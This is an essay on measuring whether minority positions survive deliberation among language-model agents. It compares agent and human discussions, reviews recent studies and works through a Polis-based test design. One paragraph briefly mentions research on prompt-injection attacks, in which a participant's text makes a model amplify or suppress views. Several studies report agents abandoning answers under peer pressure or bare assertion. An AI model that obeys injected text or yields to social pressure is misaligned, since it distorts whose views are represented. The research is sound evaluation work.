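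Young's worry also applies inside an enclave. She notes that people in the same social group usually disagree widely about politics, and that those who try to define what the group has in common tend to treat some members' experience as normal and silence the rest. An enclave of disabled people may not agree on one position on AI, and if it does, the most confident speakers may have chosen it.

Karpowitz and colleagues give enclaves qualified support, and want participants to have contact with the wider policy debate both before and after them. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* likewise treats enclaves as one stage in a larger conversation. For a survival test, the enclave opinion is therefore best used as an additional measurement between the first survey and the mixed discussion. Researchers who used it as the only baseline would not notice if the enclave itself had changed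 the position.

### Recognition instead of the number of supporters

All the baselines so far count supporters or measure how strongly they hold a view. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) offer a reason to measure meta-consensus instead, which is agreement about which values, beliefs and policies are legitimate to hold. They think people should reach this agreement but go on disagreeing about the values, beliefs and policies themselves. Meta-consensus comes in three forms.

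| | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone ranks liberty above the common good | Everyone accepts that both are legitimate values |
| Beliefs | Everyone thinks that the rule will reduce harm | Everyone accepts that it is reasonable to think so, and reasonable to doubt it |
| Preferences | Everyone wants the same rule | Everyone agrees on what the options are and how they relate to each other |

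A position can lose supporters and gain recognition at the same time. In one case, a citizens' jury of 12 considered a road through a rainforest in northern Australia. Before the discussion, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. Afterwards, seven jurors wanted to close the road. The other options had lost support overall, but no juror was hostile to the local community's needs before or after the discussion, and more jurors had come to think that protecting the community and protecting the forest were compatible.

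Another case shows that recognition can grow even when nobody changes sides. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. The Christians considered AIDS a moral issue, and a gay activist refused to go on until the group treated it as a matter of public health. The two sides agreed in writing that prevention methods had to suit communities with a range of moral perspectives. They accepted both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still objected to one of the two.

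A test that counted supporters would show no change in Colorado and miss what the participants achieved. People whose view will always be in the minority may care more about whether others take it seriously than about whether its support falls from 30% to 24%. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes meta-consensus as something that genuine deliberation ought to produce and that researchers can study empirically.

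A survival test could measure recognition by asking opponents whether a reasonable person could hold the position and whether a decision should take it into account. Suppose 28 of 70 opponents say yes before the discussion and 57 of 76 say yes afterwards. Support falls by six points, but recognition among opponents rises from 40% to 75%. The question should be about the view and not its holders because, as Dryzek and Niemeyer point out, a Christian may "love the sinner" and still refuse to consider the sin.

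Every meta-consensus excludes something, and Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that it shouldn't include Nazi values or crackpot science. They also warn that recognising racist values too early could have weakened the campaign against racial discrimination. They collect seven tests from critics of consensus for deciding which values deserve recognition. For example, a value shouldn't be dogmatic or subordinate other people. The Colorado agreement passed only three of the seven tests. Politicians can also manipulate what counts as legitimate, as when a US Secretary of the Interior tried to distinguish environmentalists from Americans.

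People who speak in unapproved ways may find it as hard to win recognition as to win votes. One of the seven tests, which comes from Young, excludes private, self-regarding desires. Yet she also complains that others dismiss workers' demands for higher wages as a special interest. Someone has to decide whether a worker is asking for justice or only for money, and the decision may depend on how well the worker phrases the demand.

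A language model can easily recognize a minority position without acting on it, by writing that both sides have legitimate concerns and then recommending exactly what the majority wanted. In Colorado, by contrast, recognition led to measures that each side would otherwise have blocked. If a test measured only recognition, a group that lost every vote could still receive a perfect score. A test should therefore check whether the position influenced the outcome, or at least whether the final text states it in words that its supporters accept.

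### Comparing agents with people

To learn whether AI agents treat minorities worse than people do, researchers can compare a discussion among agents with a human discussion of the same question. Suppose a position starts with 30% support in both.

| | Before | After | Loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 24% | 6 points | 0.8 |
| AI agents | 30% | 6% | 24 points | 0.2 |

Measured from the start, the agents lost 24 points. Measured against people, they lost 18 points too many. In general, with $b$ for the share before, $a$ for the share after, and subscripts for agents and humans,

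$$\text{excess loss} = (b_{\text{agents}} - a_{\text{agents}}) - (b_{\text{humans}} - a_{\text{humans}})$$

The excess in points depends on how common the position was at the start. If it had started at 10% and fallen to 8% among people and 2% among agents, the excess would be only six points, although retention would be the same as before. Both the excess and retention are therefore worth reporting. The human figure is also uncertain. If it comes from a random sample of 300 people, the 24% has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the excess could easily be 13 or 23 points.

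Whether the comparison is fair depends first on what the researcher wants to claim. A city that plans to replace a public meeting with AI agents needs to know whether the agents do worse than the meeting. The figure from the human meeting is then the right standard, even if loud people dominate the meeting. But matching that figure doesn't show that the agents treat minorities fairly, because the meeting may not have done so.

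For either claim, the human and agent discussions have to be alike. People and agents should answer the same question, read the same briefing, have about the same number of allies in their groups, and decide in the same way. If the agents must sign a joint statement, a citizens' jury is a better comparison than a deliberative poll, because participants in a deliberative poll never have to agree.

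Some people answer a survey at random because they have no opinion, whereas agents that receive a position in their instructions don't. A human control group that answers both surveys without discussion can correct for this. If support in the control group fell from 30% to 28%, discussion accounts for only four of the six points by which support fell among the people who deliberated. If agents that don't discuss the question keep their positions, the agents' excess drop due to discussion is 20 points instead of 18.

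The human figure includes the effect of domination if some people gave up their position because others outranked, interrupted or ignored them. If this explains four of the six points lost, a fairer discussion would have ended with the minority at 28%, and the agents' excess loss would be 22 points. If it explains all six, the excess would be 24 points, the same as the agents' total loss from the start. The excess could be even larger, because in a fair discussion the minority might have won people over and ended at 35%.

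Human support after deliberation can also be too high. If people ignored a fact that should have reduced support to 10%, the agents' 6% is only four points too low. A good discussion could therefore produce either more or less support than the human results show.

An excess of zero would be the most misleading result. If high-status participants pushed support for a position from 30% to 6% in a human meeting, and agents trained on human conversation reproduced that drop, the excess would be zero and the agents would pass the test. Deveaux argues that relations of subordination in private and social life readily carry over into political deliberation, so a trained moderator and balanced materials in the human meeting aren't enough to rule this out.

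Comparing the human participants who abandoned a position with those who kept it can give some evidence of domination. Suppose 90 people in a sample of 300 hold the position before deliberation and 72 hold it afterwards, with no one joining them. Half of the original 90 have a degree, but 15 of the 18 who changed their minds don't. That would be a reason to suspect that participants with degrees dominated the discussion, though those without may also have had more to learn from the briefing.

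Organisers could get better evidence from an experiment in which the minority members of half the mixed groups, chosen at random, meet on their own first. All the groups would have the same briefing and the same opponents, so if support ended at 29% in those groups and 24% in the others, preparation and allies would account for the five points. The researcher would still need to find out whether meeting separately gave the minority members better arguments or only made them more stubborn, for instance by asking them afterwards to state the best case against their own view.

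## How tests with language-model agents use minority positions

Few published experiments start from a minority position for which we know who holds it and what share of a population they make up. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mostly use opinions that people wrote, records of what politicians said and did, or values and stances that the researchers assigned to the agents.

### Opinions and records from real people

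*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 3,000 free-form opinions as part of a dataset called DeliberationBank. Five models wrote 750 summaries in total, each based on a sample of these opinions. For each summary, six new participants wrote their own opinion on the question and rated how well the summary represented it. The researchers used most of the ratings from these 4,500 people to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary.

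DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made little difference. The judge's scores correlate with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge. This correlation is still too weak to rely on the judge's score for any single opinion.

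To study minorities, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find the 10% of answers with the most unusual content, for which the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. The gap between randomly chosen groups of the same sizes was 0.001 to 0.002, so the larger gaps are probably not due to chance.

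Neither method specifically identifies minority positions. Some people who felt alone in their opinion held a common one, such as a participant who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. One of the unusual answers came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, which isn't a stance anyone would contest. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people, with a Jaccard index below 0.1. The researchers knew whether each participant was positive, negative or neutral about tariffs. They looked for unusual answers within each of these camps, whereas a survival test would compare the camps with each other.

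*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* instead builds agents from the legislative records of Swiss lawmakers, such as their speeches and votes. Each agent can consult a network that links what its lawmaker said and did on a topic. Agents from the same party then deliberate, and the thesis examines whether their joint statement covers more of the views within the party than its official communications do.

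Real people hold these positions, and anyone can check an agent against the public record. The record may understate dissent, because lawmakers who disagree with their party often have reasons to vote with it anyway. The thesis also studies attacks in which a participant's contribution contains instructions that make a model amplify one view or suppress another. Researchers who feed raw public comments to their agents should check for such instructions first. Otherwise, they may blame the deliberation when one participant's instructions caused a minority position to be lost.

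### Values assigned by researchers

Sela, whose agents judged policies from assigned values, tested whether running each agent on a different model reduces artificial agreement. Three agents each argued for one of three options. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing each other's rankings. Sela ran 120 of these deliberations, half on child welfare and half on housing.

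The main measure is how far the first choices concentrate on one option. If the most popular option gets $v$ of the seven votes, it is

$$\frac{v - 7/3}{7 - 7/3}$$

which is 14.3% for the most even split possible and 100% if everyone agrees. (The published formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but Sela's figures fit only the unrounded version.)

| | All agents on one model | Agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
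| Child welfare | 70.9%, or 5.6 votes for the top option | 46.1%, or 4.5 votes |
| Housing | 46.0%, or 4.5 votes | 22.9%, or 3.4 votes |

Using different models spread the votes, but that doesn't show that the agents kept their values. Seven agents that voted at random would average 28.8%, more than the different models scored on housing. The votes weren't random, since the evaluator that valued pragmatism chose public housing in 91% of runs. But that evaluator always ran on Mistral-7B, and public housing won 23 of 25 runs when all seven evaluators ran on that model. Its votes may therefore reflect Mistral-7B's tendency to choose public housing rather than the value of pragmatism.

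Sela thinks that agents also lose their minority values because the majority's arguments persuade them during the debate. That is plausible, but the evaluators voted only once, after the debate, so their votes can't show whether anyone changed sides. Sela found that concentration stayed about the same after a rewrite that made the child-welfare options more equally attractive. This makes one-sided descriptions an unlikely cause, but the models could still have shared a preference from the start.

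In earlier designs, Sela let evaluators reconsider. Those that saw the others' critiques tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised, while those that reread only their own reasoning never changed their vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, either keep a position or give it up completely. Larger models may well behave differently.

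Sela also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned value, and gave the better-rated evaluators more weight. Concentration fell to 40.8% on child welfare but rose to 26.6% on housing. Sela attributes the rise to the two best-rated values, whose evaluators both usually chose deregulation. If so, the measure got worse because a position with few supporters gained influence, so the change did not hurt that minority.

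### Assigned stances and lost facts

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 discussed 1,754 cases for three rounds each. Each agent started with an assigned yes-or-no answer and its own selection of facts. The 710 ethical cases come from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and human judges had disagreed about all of these cases. The other 1,044 cases come from news articles on public issues.

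By the end, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer. Discussion seems to have caused much of this loss. On the news cases, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the important facts over three rounds without contact and 68% when they all talked to each other. Individual agents lost 61% to 85% by the Jaccard index, but this index exaggerates the losses because it also falls when an agent learns new facts. An agent that keeps its own four facts and adds four from others scores only 0.5.

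The paper measures the diversity of stances with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents with stance $\theta$. It is zero when all the agents agree, and it fell from round to round. But three agents for yes and two for no have the same entropy as two for yes and three for no. If one agent changes sides, the minority becomes the majority and the measure stays the same. A survival test therefore has to follow each position separately.

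Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their stances apart but barely slowed the loss of facts. An agent can therefore keep its position while the evidence for it disappears from the discussion, and a final count of supporters would not show this.

In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other, the majority's final stance matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. A minority position that the model already favours therefore probably has an advantage it wouldn't have among people.

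### Positions from citizens' assemblies

None of these experiments takes its positions from Polis opinion groups, but one related study, *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), uses data from citizens' assemblies. It analyses 1,980 runs, with 11 combinations of models, in which five agents answered surveys from 12 assemblies. In two thirds of the runs, the agents deliberated between the first survey and the second. The agents in the main study had no assigned positions.

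The surveys ask participants to rate a list of considerations, such as whether insurers have too much influence, and to rank a few policies. The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also rank the policies alike:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |\rho_C - \rho_P|$$

For each pair of participants, $\rho_C$ is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and $\rho_P$ is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The average is over all pairs. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.5, the index for that pair is 0.4.

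The index comes from research on meta-consensus, so it measures how far participants share an understanding of a question, not whether they still hold any particular position. If all five agents adopt the majority's ratings and rankings, every correlation is 1 and the index reaches its maximum. Flechtner therefore also measures how far apart the participants' answers are.

| | People | Agents told how to deliberate well |
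|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between participants before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The agents argued about as politely and thoroughly as people do, but they began with a third as much diversity. Agents without assigned positions are a poor source of minority positions because most of the disagreement is missing before the discussion starts.

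Flechtner then tried to add it in a pilot of 60 runs on three of the topics. On each topic, Flechtner sorted the human participants into five clusters by their ratings before deliberation. For each cluster, a model turned the five considerations on which the members differed most from the average into a description of a viewpoint. A second model had to recover at least three of the five considerations from the description. Each of the five agents then received one description.

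This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a survival test with positions from a public exercise, but the positions are doubtful for three reasons. First, each cluster got one agent in five whatever its size. On Swiss health policy, the clusters had 21, 12, 11, 11 and 1 members, so one person had as much weight as 21 others. Second, the method repeats the weakness of Polis's representative statements. The model was told that a cluster "rates very high" any selected consideration it rated above the average, even if its members were only less opposed to it than everyone else. Third, the model had to describe policies, trade-offs and worries from only the five considerations, so it must have made up much of the description. No one asked the assembly members whether they recognised their views.

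The descriptions raised the starting distance between agents to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not rise. After deliberation, the agents agreed more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had moved closer on both, especially the policies. Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic because it is so small. The pilot reports agreement across each group, not whether any one cluster's position persisted, though that should be easy to calculate from the agents' answers before and after deliberation.

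### What a changed answer means

When an agent gives up a minority position, the others may have persuaded it, it may have conformed, or it may have changed its answer independently of them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, distinguish some of these causes. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. On the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions. In the first it only reconsidered its answer, in the second it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

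| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer after merely reconsidering | 1,923 | 37% |
| Kept it on reconsidering, but adopted another agent's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18% |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted another agent's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 3% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32% |

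In 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, it changed that answer after seeing its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues count only these 960 cases as strict conformity. A researcher who only compared answers before and after agents saw their peers' answers would have found 2,436 changes and might have attributed them all to social pressure. In more than half of those cases, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.

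Another experiment, by Hao and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that the 487 cases were persuasion, although they look like it. The researchers showed agents a wrong answer from a single peer, using questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.8% of the time when the peer merely asserted that it was correct, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, adopted the wrong answer less often with the generic text than with the bare assertion. For at least some models, an agent that changes its answer after reading an argument may be responding more to the presence of an argument than to its content.

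The amount of change without any contact also varies widely by model. It was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. A survival test has to measure this change for every model, because otherwise a minority position might appear to lose most of its supporters when the agents were only inconsistent.

Ni and Zou, who found the unstated premise of the original answer inside agents that had given in, also ran a control in which they hid the agent's earlier answer before asking again. Agents that had given in still represented the premise in all four models, between 25 and 43 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The model can therefore work out the premise from the question alone, so finding it there doesn't mean that the agent remembers its old answer, let alone that it privately prefers it. When Ni and Zou tried to strengthen the premise inside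 the models, the original answer came back in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it also raised the share of questions on which three unanimous peers persuaded it, from 8% to 89%. Two tests of whether minority positions survive could easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same model just because only one of them showed agents their first answers.

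### From factual questions to questions about values

Both studies use questions with correct answers, so their numbers don't apply directly to a dispute about liberty and the common good. In Hao and colleagues' study, 349 of the 960 conforming agents corrected a mistake and 295 made a new one. A question about values has no answer key, so researchers couldn't sort the changes this way. Disagreement from others is also weaker evidence on such a question, so the same rate of yielding would be harder to defend.

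It isn't clear whether agents would give up a position set in their instructions more or less often than a guess about chemistry. They might hold the position more firmly, or they might give it up more easily because they have no information that contradicts the other side.

The search for hidden premises is even harder to transfer. The question about the Sagrada Familia determines which country is involved, but asking whether liberty should come first doesn't determine any comparable premise. If researchers put the position in an agent's instructions and later found traces of it in the model's activations, this might only show that the model had processed its instructions.

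Researchers can still use the design of Hao and colleagues' study to ask agents about values, repeating each question with no new information, with only the others' positions, and with both their positions and their reasons.

### Building a test item from a Polis export

This example uses invented numbers for a conversation about chatbots. Before looking at any groups, a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the statements for a later check. The researcher then cleans the votes as the resampling check requires and applies Polis's seven-vote minimum, which leaves 900 participants. Polis's method places 270 of them (30%) in one group, which reappears in most of the resampled runs. If it hadn't, the researcher would have had to define the minority by votes on hand-picked statements.

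The next task is to find statements that most of the group agrees with and most other people disagree with. If someone outside the group passes on a statement, that doesn't count as disagreement.

| Statement | Group agrees | Others disagree | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare | 78% | 64% | Keep |
| The AI should let adults make risky choices after one warning | 74% | 58% | Keep |
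| The AI should never lecture its users | 81% | 22% | Drop, because few others reject it |
| Governments should not regulate AI at all | 38% | 80% | Drop, because most of the group doesn't accept it |

The researcher then checks whether the same people accept both of the remaining statements. Of the 900 participants, 200 voted on both. Of these, 50 agreed with both, 125 disagreed with at least one, and the other 25 passed on at least one and disagreed with neither. The 50 who agreed with both hold the position, whichever group Polis put them in, so the position's share is 25%, not the group's 30%. If the 200 voters were a random sample, the margin of error would be 6 points, but they probably aren't.

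The written position should contain what these people agreed with and nothing else:

> An AI system should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. After one warning, it should let adults make risky choices.

That gives an agent little material for an argument. If the test needs reasons, the best way to get them is to ask people who hold the position, and to ask its opponents for theirs in the same way. If a model writes the arguments instead, it should write them for both sides, and the researcher should report that no participant supplied them.

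Someone then has to check that the text expresses the view of the people who hold it. Polis participants are usually anonymous, so the researcher may need to recruit new people, have them vote on the two statements, and ask those who agree with both whether the text says what they think. The researcher can show some of them a version with one claim reversed to find out whether they read it carefully. The researcher should decide beforehand what share has to accept the text, such as 80%.

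A cheaper check uses the statements set aside at the start. A model reads only the written position and predicts how the 50 holders voted on those statements. Its predictions should be more accurate than guessing the most common vote among all participants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses a similar check for individuals. Its models were trained on the choices that Brazilian volunteers made between policies from two presidential candidates. They predicted choices they hadn't seen more accurately than a rule that everyone always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. In the chatbot example, a failure could mean that the text misses what the holders have in common, or that the statements set aside have little to do with liberty. Asking people is therefore better when the budget allows it.

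### Running and scoring the test

Eight agents reproduce the shares among the 200 voters exactly, with two holding the position, five opposing it and one undecided. The researcher runs the discussion 50 times, varying the order of speakers and which model plays which side so that, unlike in Sela's study, no position depends on one model. More runs make the result for these models more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how many people hold the position.

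The agents' instructions can also affect whether they keep their positions. In Flechtner's pilot, agents were told to adopt their viewpoint consistently in the surveys and the deliberation, so an agent that kept its position may only have been obeying. To test whether a minority position survives deliberation, it is better to tell agents that their assigned viewpoint is only a starting point and that they may change it if they hear good reasons.

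For the baseline, each agent answers privately after reading the briefing and before the discussion starts. In a parallel copy of each run, the agents answer a second time without hearing the others. Each agent should see its own first answer in both versions or in neither. If people have discussed the same question under similar conditions, the researcher can also compare the agents' loss of minority positions with theirs.

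Suppose that all 100 agents that received the position, two in each run, state it in their first answer. In the parallel copy without discussion, 92 repeat that answer. After the discussion, 55 still hold the position, and 15 of the other 300 agents have adopted it. Retention is 70/100, or 0.7, because it includes the new holders, but only 55% of the original holders remain. Eight of the 45 losses would probably have occurred without any discussion, so the discussion probably accounts for the other 37.

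Whether a minority position survives in the final rule can be tested by applying the rule to cases on which the two sides disagree, such as an adult who has already had a warning and asks how to climb a mountain alone in winter. If the chatbot has to help under the rule, the position has influenced the outcome. People who hold the position can then judge whether the rule represents them. Searching the rule for the word "liberty" instead would repeat the mistake of looking for "common good" in the chatbot constitution.

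To measure survival in the record, a reader who doesn't know the agents' positions checks whether the write-up includes both parts of the view and attributes it to some of the participants. The researcher should also note whether the write-up gives a roughly correct share, because "one participant felt" and "a quarter of participants argued" leave very different impressions. The researcher should report these three results side by side, because an average could hide that a position survived in every write-up but never affected a decision.

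### Two controls

Write-ups leave things out whoever said them. The first control is therefore a majority position of the same length, with the same number of claims:

> An AI system should put collective welfare ahead of individual liberty. Even after one warning, it should steer adults away from risky choices.

Suppose the minority position appears in full in 60% of the write-ups. If the majority position appears in full in 65%, the write-ups are probably too short to cover either position properly. If it appears in full in 98%, they favour the majority. This comparison is most useful for judging the written record. It is less useful for judging the outcome, because the majority is supposed to have more influence there.

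The second control reverses the numbers. Five agents start with the liberty position, two start with the opposite view, and one is undecided. The briefing, models and everything else stay the same. Researchers can then see, for each position, how many of the agents that started with it keep it when they are in the minority and when they are in the majority.

| | Two of eight agents hold it | Five of eight agents hold it |
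|---|---|---|
| Liberty first | 55% keep it | 60% keep it |
| Common good first | 88% keep it | 96% keep it |

In this example, a position loses only 5 to 8 points from being outnumbered. With the same number of agents behind it, liberty does 33 to 36 points worse than the common good, most likely because the models lean toward the common good or produce arguments for it more easily. Without the second control, the researcher would have seen 45% of a minority give up its position and attributed the change to the majority.
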